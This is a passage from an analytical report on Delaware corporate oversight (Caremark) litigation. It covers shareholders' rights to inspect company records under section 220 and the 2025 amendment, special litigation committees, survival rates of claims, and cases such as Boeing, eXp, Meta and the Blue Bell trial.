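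Delaware's judges had recommended since the 1990s that shareholders inspect company records before suing. This practice became central to oversight litigation after 2019, when Jack Marchand used board documents to show that Blue Bell's directors had never discussed food safety. Shapira observes in *Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases* that by the time a judge first considers an oversight claim, the regulators' findings and the inspected records usually give a good idea of what the directors knew at the time.

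A dispute over opioids made it easier for shareholders to inspect company records. Shareholders of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen asked for records on how its board had overseen opioid shipments, and the company refused. The law firm Fox Rothschild reports that the Court of Chancery ordered the company to produce board-level documents about opioid investigations. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2020. It held that shareholders with a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing generally do not have to show that they could win a lawsuit over it, or even say that they intend to sue.

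This mattered for oversight claims because almost all of them look hopeless at the start, when the shareholder knows that something terrible happened but not what the directors had heard. If companies could have refused inspection on the ground that the eventual lawsuit would probably fail, shareholders could seldom have discovered which claims had merit.

Courts remain strict about the procedure for inspecting company records. In a case about the sports streaming company FloSports, the Delaware Supreme Court (2025) upheld a refusal of inspection partly because the shareholders had signed their sworn statements two weeks before signing the demand, with no evidence that the demand had stayed substantially the same in between. They had also tried to add a new demand to their lawsuit before the company's five days to respond to it had passed.

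In March 2026 the same court was more generous about what a shareholder may use to support a suspicion. The dispute began with news reports about Paramount's controlling shareholder, who had allegedly blocked a sale of the company and sold her own stake first. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that shareholders may rely on hearsay if it is reliable enough. They may also use evidence that appears after they send the demand, but only in exceptional circumstances. The justices split three to two, which Rosenello and Brown consider very rare in a case about access to records. The shareholder seeking the records had sued in 2024, under the older version of the statute.

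### The 2025 amendment

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature rewrote section 220. The old version referred to "books and records" without defining them, so judges decided case by case what a shareholder needed. The Delaware Code now lists nine kinds of document, from the charter and bylaws to three years of annual financial statements. Three are especially useful for an oversight claim:

- minutes of meetings of the board and its committees
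- materials that the board or a committee received "in connection with actions taken"
- the questionnaires in which directors and officers disclose ties that might affect their independence

The list does not include emails or reports that stayed with management. The company may black out passages not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose.

The change in the law affects shareholders' access to emails less than it appears to. Morris James describes a December 2025 decision about the advertising company The Trade Desk, in which the Court of Chancery still applied the old law. Even under that law, informal materials such as emails were "the exception and not the rule", and the magistrate had allowed the shareholder to see only formal board documents.

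The phrase "actions taken" could matter more, because an oversight claim is usually about a board that took no action. Suppose managers show the battery maker's directors a slide about fires, and the directors thank them and move on to the next topic. The company could argue that it need not produce the slide, because the board did nothing in connection with it. On that reading of the amendment, the company could withhold exactly the warnings its directors ignored. A judge might answer that a board acts when it receives a report and decides to leave the matter to management. The wording permits either reading, though the company's is closer to ordinary usage.

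Boeing's shareholders had inspected its records before the amendment, and much of their complaint described routine updates to the board. Under the amended statute, a company could dispute whether it must hand over such updates. The amendment should hinder claims like Marchand's, that a board had no system at all, less, because a shareholder needs only the minutes to show that they never mention food safety.

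A shareholder can still ask for more records in two situations. If the company has no minutes or annual financial statements, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent". The court may also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" for them and proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that they are necessary and essential.

### How judges have applied it

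The most detailed interpretation so far is in *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025). Robert Moran, the former chief executive and largest outside shareholder of the events website Unation, demanded records so he could value his shares and look into possible mismanagement. Unation's chairman rejected the demand, but the company never sent a lawyer to court, so Wright accepted Moran's allegations as true and gave him nearly everything he had asked for.

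Wright interpreted the undefined terms fairly generously for shareholders. A demand is specific enough if the company can tell why the shareholder wants the records and what sort of documents to look for. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery interprets Senate Bill 21's amended books and records* sets out the other main definitions. A document is a functional equivalent if a reasonable reader would learn substantially the same things from it as from the missing record. A shareholder has a compelling need for a document if it is "pivotal" to the purpose of the inspection and contains information unavailable elsewhere.

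Unation had kept even its own chief executive from seeing its minutes and accounts. Wright inferred that some of these records probably didn't exist, so Moran could get substitutes for those. A company with proper minutes is in a much better position because, according to JD Supra's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision*, the statute forbids a judge to order functional equivalents of records the company already has. This gives companies a new reason to keep minutes, though little reason to make them detailed.

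It is harder to say how a shareholder in an oversight case would prove a compelling need. Suppose the minutes of the battery maker's safety committee record only that "management gave an update on product safety". The slides from that meeting are pivotal, but the shareholder has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential, without having seen them. Inspection was supposed to solve the problem of needing evidence to get evidence, but here the problem returns on a smaller scale. A judge could avoid it by holding that minutes this vague are themselves good evidence of the need for the slides.

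A ruling two weeks before *Moran* does not settle this, because it was not about oversight. According to *Chancery Interprets New Section 220 for the Scope of a Books and Records Demand* (2026), a magistrate ordered additional records for a shareholder who wanted to value an investment. The magistrate based the test for compelling need on the demanding test courts use before making a party hand over its lawyers' working papers.

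### Evidence for either side

Gaps in a company's records can help a shareholder who sues its directors. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), according to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge drew inferences against the directors from what their minutes left out. The shareholder had inspected the company's records before suing, so it was reasonable to infer that the board had not discussed subjects missing from the minutes.

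Full records tend to help the directors. Once a complaint quotes from an inspected document, the defendants can give the judge the rest of it, under a doctrine called incorporation by reference. The defendants in the Boeing case attached well over a hundred exhibits. The shareholders had cited a December 2022 presentation in which managers marked staffing, quality, the supply chain and factory health as yellow or red risks to the 737 MAX production rate. The same presentation recorded a postponement of the production targets, which Zurn counted in the directors' favor.

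The amended statute strengthens the defendants' position. A company may now refuse to produce its records unless the shareholder agrees to treat all of them as part of any later complaint, including those it never quotes. This prevents a plaintiff from relying on only the alarming part of a slide. But the judge then sees formal papers that managers wrote for the board, often with lawyers' advice, and none of the emails that might contradict them. The judge can learn little from a slide about whether anyone expected a proposed fix to work.

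Judges are supposed to check whether the complaint describes these papers accurately and to give the shareholder the benefit of any remaining doubt. When a report describes real efforts, as Boeing's did, little doubt remains. Shareholders still have to inspect the records to have any chance, because without them they can seldom say what individual directors knew.

A shareholder who survives a motion to dismiss can still lose control of the lawsuit later. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation* (2025), the judge noted that defendants may contest futility again at summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case before trial on the evidence gathered so far. The court may limit discovery to that issue first. The shareholder may therefore have to prove futility with evidence before getting to the merits.

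### Special litigation committees

Even when at least half of a board has a conflict, the board can still give its power over the claim to a special litigation committee of directors who had no part in the events, often people it has just appointed. The committee investigates, usually with its own lawyers, and decides whether the company should pursue the claim, settle it or drop it. If it chooses to drop the claim, it asks the court to dismiss the suit.

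Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Zapata v. Maldonado*, the committee must first prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge may then apply the court's own business judgment and let the suit continue even if the committee did nothing wrong. This is more scrutiny than a board's refusal of a demand receives, but the judge is still mostly reviewing the committee's work, not deciding whether the directors are liable.

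For years, few oversight claims survived long enough to need such a committee. The first to test one was *Chou*, another case about AmerisourceBergen, this time over cancer drugs. A subsidiary had collected the small surplus that manufacturers leave in each vial, which was not meant for patients, and sold it in syringes. This broke several regulations and cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in fines. Shareholders inspected the company's records and filed a detailed complaint, and the court found enough signs of ignored red flags to let the case proceed.

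AmerisourceBergen then added a director to its board and made that director the sole member of a committee, which concluded that pursuing the claims would not be in the company's interest. The shareholders objected that the new director had social ties to some of the defendants and had not investigated properly. In November 2023 the court rejected both objections and dismissed the suit, and the shareholders appealed.

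Shapira argues that courts should trust these committees less in oversight cases than in others. A committee's investigation is valuable when nobody knows what happened, but in an oversight case regulators and shareholders have usually found out a good deal already. Oversight failures also often harm outsiders. Directors can reasonably judge whether it is worth trying to recover money that another director took from the company, but it makes less sense to let them decide whether to pursue directors who enriched the company at the public's expense. The law forbids directors to treat lawbreaking as a business decision, and Shapira asks why a committee of directors may make a business decision to excuse it.

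The 2025 amendment weakens the first part of this argument. If shareholders can inspect little besides formal board papers, a committee that reads the emails and interviews the directors may learn much that shareholders could not. The comparison with lawbreaking is also inexact, because a company that drops a lawsuit does not break the law again, and regulators may already have punished it. Shapira's point about deterrence is stronger. Directors have less to fear from oversight claims if they expect a friendly new director to end any suit that survives, and the outsiders harmed by the failure have no say in that decision.

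A committee can also delay a case. In *In re Abbott Laboratories Infant Formula Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Harjani, 2025), a one-member committee asked a federal court in Illinois to pause a suit over tainted baby formula for six months while it investigated the surviving claims. The shareholders objected that Abbott had waited too long to create the committee and that the member was not independent. The judge granted the request in part.

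Courts often grant such pauses to avoid making the parties pay for discovery on a claim that the committee may drop. But the Southern District of Ohio (2021), a federal court, warned in a suit involving the electricity company FirstEnergy that if committees were entitled to pauses, companies could stall lawsuits by timing a committee's creation and slowing its investigation. It noted that judges have refused a pause when, for example, the company formed its committee late or the case had already been on hold for a long time while the defendants tried to have it dismissed.

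## How often oversight claims survive, and what the survivors had in common

Most oversight suits end at the motion to dismiss, so researchers usually study the doctrine by counting the suits that survive that motion. Roughly one in four survived in the three years after *Marchand*, the 2019 Blue Bell decision. A surviving claim is still unproven, because the judge has decided only that the alleged facts, if true, could support it.

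### The counts

Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2022), in *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw*, reviewed the 21 published opinions in which Delaware trial judges had ruled on motions to dismiss oversight claims since *Marchand*. Four of the first nine claims survived (about 44%), all in rulings issued by August 2020. Over the next two years, judges allowed one of twelve claims to proceed (about 8%), which was the suit over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes.

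The apparently steep drop is based on only 21 results, so chance could explain it, though that is not the most likely explanation. In a random ordering of those results, at least four of the five survivors would fall among the first nine about 8% of the time.

Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, who practice at a Delaware firm that often defends directors, suggest that boards may have paid more attention to risk after *Marchand* and so given plaintiffs less to complain about. This is doubtful because oversight suits take years to reach a ruling, and many of the later opinions concerned what directors did or failed to do before *Marchand* was decided in June 2019. The 2021 Boeing ruling, for example, was about crashes in 2018 and 2019.

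A change in the mix of lawsuits could also explain the drop. Shapira observes that shareholders now bring an oversight suit after almost every corporate fiasco. Suppose lawyers sue over ten disasters in one period and four claims survive. Encouraged, they sue over thirty in the next, including many weak cases, and five survive. The success rate has fallen from 40% to 17%, even though more boards are facing litigation and no judge has become stricter.

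Yehonatan Shiman compiled a longer record of Delaware oversight decisions, from 1996 to 2024. Shiman found that judges let claims proceed more than twice as often when the misconduct caused severe physical or mental harm as when it only cost investors money. Shiman also found that Republican and Democratic judges applied the doctrine in much the same way.

The finding about harm is surprising, because a derivative suit recovers the company's loss and the victims get nothing from it. Judges may sympathize with people who have been hurt. But industries that can kill people, such as aviation and medicine, also have the most detailed safety laws, and their boards have the most obvious reason to monitor compliance. A plaintiff can therefore usually name a binding rule that was central to the business after a plane crash, but often can't after a bad loan. Comparing success rates doesn't show how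 much of the difference comes from sympathy.

Any count of opinions also leaves a good deal out:

- Some shareholders inspect a company's records, find nothing useful and never sue. Including their complaints would lower the success rate.
- Some companies settle before a judge rules. They have more reason to do so when the claim is strong, so including these cases would probably raise it.
- Shareholders also sue in other courts. Several shareholders of the drug maker Corcept brought their claims in federal court.
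- Trial judges can be wrong. A count that stops with their opinions records a dismissal even if the Delaware Supreme Court later revives the claim, as it did for AmerisourceBergen's shareholders in 2023.
- A survivor may fail later. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella count *Chou*, the case about AmerisourceBergen's cancer drugs, as a success, but a year after their article a court dismissed it at the request of a special litigation committee.

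Counts also can't capture the accidents that didn't happen because a board was afraid of being sued.

### The survivors

The table lists the best-known claims against directors that have survived since *Marchand*. It describes allegations that courts found sufficient, not findings after trial.

| Company and year of ruling | Binding rules involved | What carried the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clovis Oncology, 2019 | Protocols for testing a new drug | Reports to the board showed that managers were not following the protocol for the company's most important drug |
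| Boeing, 2021 | Airplane safety regulations | The board had no system of its own for monitoring safety |
| Walmart, 2023 | Controlled-substances law and a settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration | Directors and officers knew that the company's pharmacies were not complying |
| AmerisourceBergen, 2023 | Rules on suspicious opioid orders | The board had received years of warnings about opioid shipments |
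| Regions Bank, 2025 | Consumer protection law on overdraft fees | The board put off ending an illegal practice until the bank could replace the revenue |
| Teligent, 2025 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules | The directors had set up no system to oversee compliance |
| eXp World Holdings, 2026 | Laws against sexual assault and trafficking | The directors learned of repeated assaults and did almost nothing |

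The other three claims that survived in the 2022 count also involved alleged lawbreaking. One was *Chou*, another concerned an oil pipeline leak that led to criminal charges, and the third concerned a company that had to correct its published earnings.

Clovis had no other product to fall back on if its lung cancer drug failed. The trial protocol counted only confirmed responses to the drug, but managers publicly reported a success rate that included unconfirmed ones. The directors could have seen the discrepancy from reports they received. As Stuhlmiller and Mammarella explain, the court inferred that directors of a young company with one important drug knew how the drug had to be tested.

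Zurn issued the 2021 Boeing ruling and dismissed the door plug suit five years later. In the earlier case, Zurn found the facts "remarkably similar" to those of *Marchand*. When the two 737 MAX jets crashed, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it. By the time of the door plug accident, Boeing had both a committee and regular discussions. The two rulings are therefore easy to reconcile, and they are the closest the case law comes to an experiment in which the board's procedures change while the company and the judge stay the same.

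AmerisourceBergen's shareholders accused its directors of ignoring subpoenas, investigations and other signs that the company was shipping opioids without proper checks. Laster thought these allegations would ordinarily have supported a claim, but he dismissed the suit because a federal judge in West Virginia had just held, after a trial, that the company had met its legal obligations there. In December 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed, holding that Laster should not have treated another court's findings as established facts so early in the case.

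Teligent's case is less useful as a guide to what shareholders can achieve because the company had gone bankrupt. Bonadurer describes the case as a warning to boards and officers about compliance, but Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* calls the bankruptcy a notable twist. A company's claims ordinarily pass to its bankruptcy estate. Whoever sues for the estate doesn't need the old board's permission, so they avoid the demand rule and its requirement to plead specific facts against at least half the directors. Their complaint only has to make the claim reasonably conceivable. Some claims that shareholders lost might have survived under those conditions.

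### Corcept, another company with one drug

Like Clovis, Corcept depended on one drug and faced shareholder accusations that it broke FDA rules. It earned most of its revenue from Korlym, which treats Cushing's syndrome, a rare hormonal disease. Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses the FDA has not approved, but its manufacturer may not market it for those uses. Corcept's revenue grew from $81 million in 2016 to $251 million in 2018. In early 2019 an investigative journalism foundation and an activist investment firm accused the company of achieving that growth through illegal marketing.

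A federal judge in California found the accusation of illegal marketing plausible enough for investors to proceed with a securities suit. In July 2025, the Delaware judge Bonnie David accepted for the sake of argument that the illegal marketing had occurred, but dismissed the oversight claim in *Ritchie v. Baker* (David, 2025) because the complaint did not show that the directors had known about it.

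The shareholder, Joel Ritchie, relied on three supposed red flags, and the board had heard an innocent explanation or other reassuring information about each of them:

- Primary care providers were writing more of the prescriptions. Their share rose from 18% to 38% during 2017, although specialists treat most patients with the disease. The presentation that reported this also suggested that the disease might be more common than doctors had thought.
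- A few doctors, whom the company called "whales", prescribed unusually large amounts. But managers told the board that Corcept was becoming less dependent on them.
- Corcept had moved its business to a new pharmacy that had no other customers. Managers said the old one had repeatedly broken its contract.

The most suspicious fact was that Corcept had also paid three of the heavy prescribers, but Ritchie did not allege that the directors knew about those payments. Clovis's board, by contrast, could compare the protocol with the results in its own papers. Corcept's directors would have had to suspect that their managers were hiding something.

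Ritchie also argued that the board had failed to set up a system for monitoring marketing. His own complaint undermined this argument by describing the directors as "well-informed" about everything important about Korlym. David treated this as a common problem for plaintiffs, because one who says the board ignored warnings usually has to admit that the board had a system that produced them.

David doubted that an oversight claim suited the case, since Corcept had suffered no corporate trauma. No regulator had fined it, and its insurers had paid the whole $14 million settlement of the securities suit. If the accusation was true, illegal marketing had made the company a lot of money. That doubt follows from the rule that a derivative suit recovers the company's losses, but the rule also leaves shareholders little to sue over when a violation is profitable and the authorities never punish it.

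### eXp, and how weak a response can be

eXp World Holdings runs an online real estate brokerage. According to the complaint, two of its leading agents drugged and raped other agents at company events over several years. eXp pays agents a share of the money earned by the people they recruit, directly or indirectly. Because the two men were below the founder and chief executive, Glenn Sanford, in this chain, Sanford profited from keeping them.

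The complaint describes repeated warnings. In September 2020 an agent posted on Facebook that she had been drugged at an event, and seven other women replied that the same had happened to them. The next month another agent sent three executives, one of whom sat on the board, an eleven-page memo about the assaults. One director heard similar accounts from twenty agents and raised the matter at two board meetings. In April 2022 she passed on advice from the company's outside lawyers to commission an independent investigation. The board had eXp employees investigate instead, and later did not nominate her for re-election.

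The directors did take some action. The company ended one agent's contract in 2020, but it continued to pay him and allowed him to keep selling houses. It suspended the other agent in February 2023, the day after four agents sued in federal court and a few days after he qualified for payments that would continue after he left.

In *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*, McCormick (2026) refused to dismiss the oversight claim against the directors. The directors conceded that they had known of the misconduct by April 2022 and did not dispute that it was a central compliance risk. The remaining issue was their response, which McCormick called "so weak as to support the inference of a bad-faith decision" to do nothing meaningful.

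In the 2023 McDonald's ruling, Laster held that even a grossly negligent response to a red flag is not bad faith. That protects directors only if they really tried to respond. McCormick distinguished McDonald's from eXp because the McDonald's directors had begun a serious response within a month of learning about the harassment. The eXp board allegedly changed no policy, delayed on purpose and helped to conceal the problem.

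The directors had cited seven dismissals, and McCormick distinguished every one. The camera maker GoPro's directors recalled a faulty product within days of seeing videos of the defect. The credit bureau TransUnion's directors, advised by outside lawyers, moved "almost immediately" to comply with a regulator's order and kept checking on what remained unfinished. In two other cases, the audit committee reports that contained the supposed red flags also described the company's plans to address them. The door plug case, which Zurn decided seven months later, fits this last pattern.

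McCormick did dismiss a claim that Sanford and two allies had an oversight duty as controlling shareholders. The three and Sanford's former spouse had agreed to vote together, and as a group owned about half the company. No Delaware court had recognized such a duty, and McCormick declined to create one.

The ruling also revealed a disagreement within the Court of Chancery. Weeks earlier, in *Brola v. Lundgren*, Will had dismissed a derivative claim against a director whose sexual harassment of employees had cost a credit repair company about $1.6 million. Will held that employment law, not the duty of loyalty, governs such conduct. McCormick declined to follow *Brola*. It was not an oversight case, and the disagreement mainly affects a separate claim that Sanford personally covered up the assaults, but eXp's directors argued that Will's reasoning should end the whole suit. Alex Brola, the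 credit repair company's co-founder, has appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court, which could resolve the split, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exec Harassment Derivative ‘Earthquake’ Meets Delaware Justices* (2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### Regions Bank, and warnings that add up

Regions' board allegedly let the bank keep charging illegal fees for a year and a half while it looked for a way to replace the revenue. Walgreens corrected its insulin billing about six months after its directors learned of the specific allegations, and the directors won their case.

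Yim and colleagues explain that McCormick's Regions decision, *Brewer v. Turner*, helped plaintiffs in two other ways. Courts had tended to treat a whistleblower's complaint as an accusation rather than evidence of wrongdoing, but McCormick accepted one as a red flag even though it came from a disgruntled former executive. She also held that several warnings can add up to a red flag when none would be enough alone.

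The second point seems to conflict with the door plug ruling, in which Zurn considered Boeing's reports by category and found no red flag in any of them. One way to reconcile the decisions is by their facts. Regions' warnings concerned the same illegal practice, so each made the others more credible. Boeing's reports covered recruitment, debris, tools, stamping and many other subjects, and a report about lost tools doesn't make it more likely that workers are failing to record removals. A judge who thought all of Boeing's problems had a common cause might still have considered the reports together. Yim and colleagues think the two opinions reflect different attitudes, with McCormick taking a broader view of liability than Zurn.

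### What separates the two groups

Every survivor in the table involved binding rules, but so did many of the failures. Corcept, Walgreens, McDonald's and Boeing in 2026 all faced credible allegations of illegal conduct. Once a plaintiff can point to a violation, the outcome depends on the board's conduct. The SolarWinds suit failed for lack of a legal violation, as did several others that Stuhlmiller and Mammarella list. One concerned a drug that failed to win approval even though the company had tested it properly. In others, the company had ignored an industry standard or had settled accusations of illegal conduct without admitting fault.

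Boards that lost had done one of three things. Some, like Blue Bell's and, in 2021, Boeing's, had no system for monitoring a central risk. Others, like those at Clovis and eXp, saw fairly direct evidence of a violation and made no real effort to stop it. Regions' directors allegedly chose to let a violation continue because ending it would be expensive. Some boards that won, like Corcept's, had heard nothing that clearly revealed a violation, and the others had responded to what they heard.

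Whether a risk is central to the company's business matters most when the board did nothing about it. In *Pettry v. Smith*, FedEx shareholders sued over illegal cigarette shipments, which were a sideline for a delivery company. The court refused to infer bad faith from widespread and serious alleged lawbreaking without further facts about the directors. A delivery company's board may never discuss cigarettes simply because it hasn't thought of them, an explanation that is not plausible for an ice cream company's board that never discusses food safety.

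Most viable oversight claims involve both a broken law and a risk central to the business. In *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (2026), Ryan Bubb, a law professor, and Gabriel Cohen, who is joining a firm that represents eXp's shareholders, think this is because courts have combined two purposes in one rule. The first is to protect shareholders from inattentive boards, which would justify a duty to monitor any serious danger to the company, whether or not it involves breaking the law. The second is to help enforce laws that protect the public, which would justify a duty to monitor compliance even where a violation would barely affect the company. In practice each purpose limits the other, so a claim usually has to fit both.

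Bubb and Cohen argue that this puts legal pressure where it is least useful. Crashes threaten an aircraft manufacturer's survival, so its board has strong reasons to care about safety even without the threat of a lawsuit. A company that benefits from a minor violation has much weaker reasons to look for it. Bubb and Cohen add that its directors may even be safer if they don't look, because a monitoring system might produce red flags that they would then have to act on.

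The argument about incentives is convincing for violations outside the core business but less convincing for central ones, because several of the surviving claims involved boards that neglected a risk that could ruin the company. Blue Bell had a strong commercial reason to keep listeria out of its ice cream, yet contamination led to a recall that left it short of cash. Self-interest evidently doesn't guarantee that a board pays attention, so a legal duty to oversee central risks may matter more than Bubb and Cohen think.

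### Whether 2019 began a new era

Shapira argued in 2021 that a new era had begun, after several oversight claims had survived in quick succession. In Shapira's account, courts had begun to expect boards to monitor mission-critical risks themselves, and more generous inspection rights let shareholders find out whether boards had done so. Shapira argued that these changes together forced boards to take seriously a duty that most commentators had considered irrelevant.

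Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, argues that this supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality". Shiman accepts that boards have changed their practices because they believe the law now demands more of them. But Shiman classified the Delaware oversight decisions since 1996 and found that judges rarely hold directors liable for failing to meet that apparent demand. On this view, lawyers and commentators have made the doctrine seem much bigger than the decisions justify.

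Shapira focuses mostly on which suits survive and how that changes the behavior of boards and plaintiffs, while Shiman emphasizes liability. Both can be right if more suits survive the first stage but few end in a judgment against directors.

The counts support a modest version of Shapira's claim. Legal Dive reported that virtually no oversight claim had survived a motion to dismiss before the recent group. Five then survived in 21 opinions, followed by those at Walmart, AmerisourceBergen, Regions, Teligent and eXp. That increase would be hard to attribute to chance, unlike the drop after August 2020.

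Oversight claims have survived in bursts, with runs of dismissals between them, rather than in a steady trend toward liability. The law firm Fried Frank named four decisions issued within a few months of one another, on Walgreens, Skechers, ProAssurance and Segway, in which the Court of Chancery stressed how hard these claims are to win. The claims in Regions, Teligent and eXp then survived within about half a year of one another, and the B. Riley and Boeing dismissals followed. With so few cases, some of this pattern may depend on which judge heard each one. McCormick wrote both the Regions and eXp opinions, and Will dismissed the suits against the directors of ProAssurance, Walgreens and B. Riley. Shiman's finding that a judge's party makes little difference doesn't rule out differences between individual judges, but nobody can tell from a handful of cases whether McCormick would have decided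 Will's cases differently.

The counts also don't show that the legal standard has changed. Judges still quote Allen's 1996 remark that an oversight claim is possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law on which to win a judgment, and they still require bad faith. Much of the increase could have come from better evidence. Jack Marchand could describe what was missing from Blue Bell's minutes because he had read them. A plaintiff with the same claim and no documents would probably have lost before any judge.

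If evidence is the main explanation for the change, the 2025 amendment narrowing shareholders' right to inspect company records could reverse much of it, even if judges keep applying the same standard. It is too early to see this effect in the results. Boeing's and Corcept's shareholders had obtained their documents under the old rules, and eXp's shareholders filed their complaint in October 2024, five months before the amendment.

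## Trials, settlements and who pays

When a judge refuses to dismiss an oversight claim, the shareholder can use discovery but has to prove the claim or settle it. Two prominent cases have reached trial since July 2025. The defendants in the Meta case settled on the second day. In the Blue Bell case, the judge had heard all the evidence by the end of March 2026 but still had not ruled that August. Nearly all the money companies have recovered through oversight claims has come from settlements, which insurers often pay.

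### What a plaintiff still has to prove

At trial, the plaintiff must show that the facts alleged in the complaint are more likely true than not. The Court of Chancery has no juries, so one judge hears the witnesses and decides whom to believe.

At trial, the plaintiff has to prove bad faith separately for each defendant. A shareholder can get past the demand rule by implicating half the board, but proof that the head of a safety committee buried a report doesn't make the other directors liable. Defendants can also now explain gaps in the record. If the minutes never mention food safety, a director can testify that the board talked about it every month and nobody wrote it down. The plaintiff's lawyers can check that account against emails and challenge it in cross-examination, which they could not do earlier.

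The neglect must also have caused the company's loss. Suppose an ice cream company's board never asked to see bacteria tests. The plaintiff has to show that if the board had asked, managers would have handed over the results and the directors would have acted on them in time. If the managers would have hidden bad results from any board committee, the lack of a committee did not cause the loss.

Then the plaintiff has to put a figure on the loss. If an outbreak cost the company $300 million, but a diligent board would have spent $40 million cleaning the plants, the neglect cost $260 million. The defendants can dispute both numbers.

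### The Meta settlement

In 2012 Facebook, now called Meta, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) by accepting an order that restricted how it shared users' data. In 2018 the public learned that an outside developer had collected personal data from millions of users without their consent. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used the data while working for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FTC accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

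Shareholders accused Facebook's leaders of ignoring red flags about these data practices. The 2012 order helped their case by making the company's handling of data a question of legal compliance and not just business judgment. They also accused the board of overpaying the FTC to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. They wanted the defendants to repay the company at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025), though other news reports put the figure at $8 billion.

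The case took more than seven years to reach trial. Scott+Scott, a law firm that represented one of the lead plaintiffs, reports 37 depositions (sworn interviews before trial) and over nine million pages of documents in its *Case Study*. The firm also obtained sanctions against Sheryl Sandberg for destroying emails related to the case.

The trial opened on July 16, 2025, before Chancellor McCormick. Jeffrey Zients, a director at the time of the FTC deal, testified that the board had its lawyers offer the agency billions of dollars but would not accept any agreement that held Zuckerberg personally responsible. Zients said the directors considered Zuckerberg essential to the business and had seen no sign that he was personally involved in the privacy failures. The testimony confirmed part of the shareholders' account, that protecting Zuckerberg was a condition of the deal, but also gave a business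 reason for it. McCormick never had to decide whether the board cared more about protecting Zuckerberg or the business, because the parties settled the next day, when Marc Andreessen was due to testify.

The settlement was for $190 million, less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought. Meta also agreed to change its whistleblower program, its standards for directors' independence and its policies on insider trading. None of these changes directly concerns users' privacy. Scott+Scott reports the total but does not say who paid it.

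Much of the $190 million may have had little to do with oversight. The accusation that directors spent the company's money to protect its chief executive is a more traditional claim of disloyalty, and it concerns a decision the board clearly made. It does not require a plaintiff to show what the directors knew about an outside developer years earlier. As Scott+Scott describes the terms, the settlement did not divide the money between the two claims, so it is weak evidence of what an oversight claim alone is worth.

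### How Blue Bell came to trial

Jack Marchand sued Blue Bell's leaders in 2017, and the Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit in 2019. The board then created a special litigation committee, which investigated and decided that the company should pursue the claims itself, whereas the committee in *Chou* had the shareholders' suit dismissed. Marchand died in 2022. In April 2024, the court let the committee hand the case over to his estate, according to CSKD, the estate's law firm.

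This history removed the obstacle that ends most oversight suits, because the company had chosen to pursue the claims. Frank Favia, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, argues in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) that this history strengthened the plaintiff's position and made the directors harder to defend.

Blue Bell made one more attempt to avoid a trial, arguing that a 2020 settlement of another lawsuit over the outbreak, for $60 million, had already disposed of Marchand's claims. The judge, Nathan Cook, rejected the argument in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) reports that the company had litigated for over five years without mentioning the settlement's effect.

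### What the Blue Bell witnesses said

The trial began on February 24, 2026. The estate accused the directors of failing to set up a system to oversee food safety, and the officers of disregarding the risk of contamination. It estimated the company's losses at $346 million.

Paul Kruse, who ran Blue Bell at the time of the outbreak, had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid a fine. In Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026), Jennifer Kay reports that Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports from the plants. He described staff and production meetings twice a week, monthly board meetings with detailed minutes, and an open-door policy for managers with concerns. Other current and former officials testified that they met more often than most boards do.

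To answer the estate's accusation under Strine's 2019 ruling, the directors need evidence that they themselves tried to keep track of food safety, which frequent meetings do not show.

The most damaging testimony came from Andy Kollman, Blue Bell's quality control manager during the outbreak and now its vice president of operations. The US Army, a large customer, had complained about high levels of coliforms, bacteria that are usually harmless but can indicate poor sanitation. Kollman responded by testing finished ice cream for dangerous bacteria, and in 2011 the tests found possible listeria. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026), Kollman testified that the chief executive then stopped further testing and had the products sold.

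Kollman's account is much stronger evidence against management than against the rest of the board. If Cook believes Kollman, the chief executive knew of a specific danger four years before the deaths and chose not to find out more, but that doesn't show that any outside director knew. The estate argues that the outside directors let managers decide what the board needed to hear. A board that leaves this choice entirely to management has no way to learn about a decision like the one Kollman described. The estate must still show that these directors knew they were neglecting their job. It must also address causation, because an executive willing to stop the tests might have hidden them from a food safety committee too.

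Cook could therefore find the officers liable and clear the outside directors. The officers are also easier to hold liable because no charter clause can excuse an officer's gross negligence in a derivative suit.

At a hearing in August 2026, the defense argued that the coliforms and listeria were unrelated. If managers believed that, the Army's complaints were not a warning about the danger that later killed people. Cook was skeptical, according to *Judge Challenges Blue Bell’s Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026), by the Texas radio station KWHI. Blue Bell had begun testing for dangerous bacteria because of those complaints, and Cook found this "extraordinarily difficult to reconcile" with a belief that coliforms and listeria were unrelated.

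Judges often press hardest on arguments they are thinking of accepting, so these remarks are a poor guide to the result. A few days after the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows".

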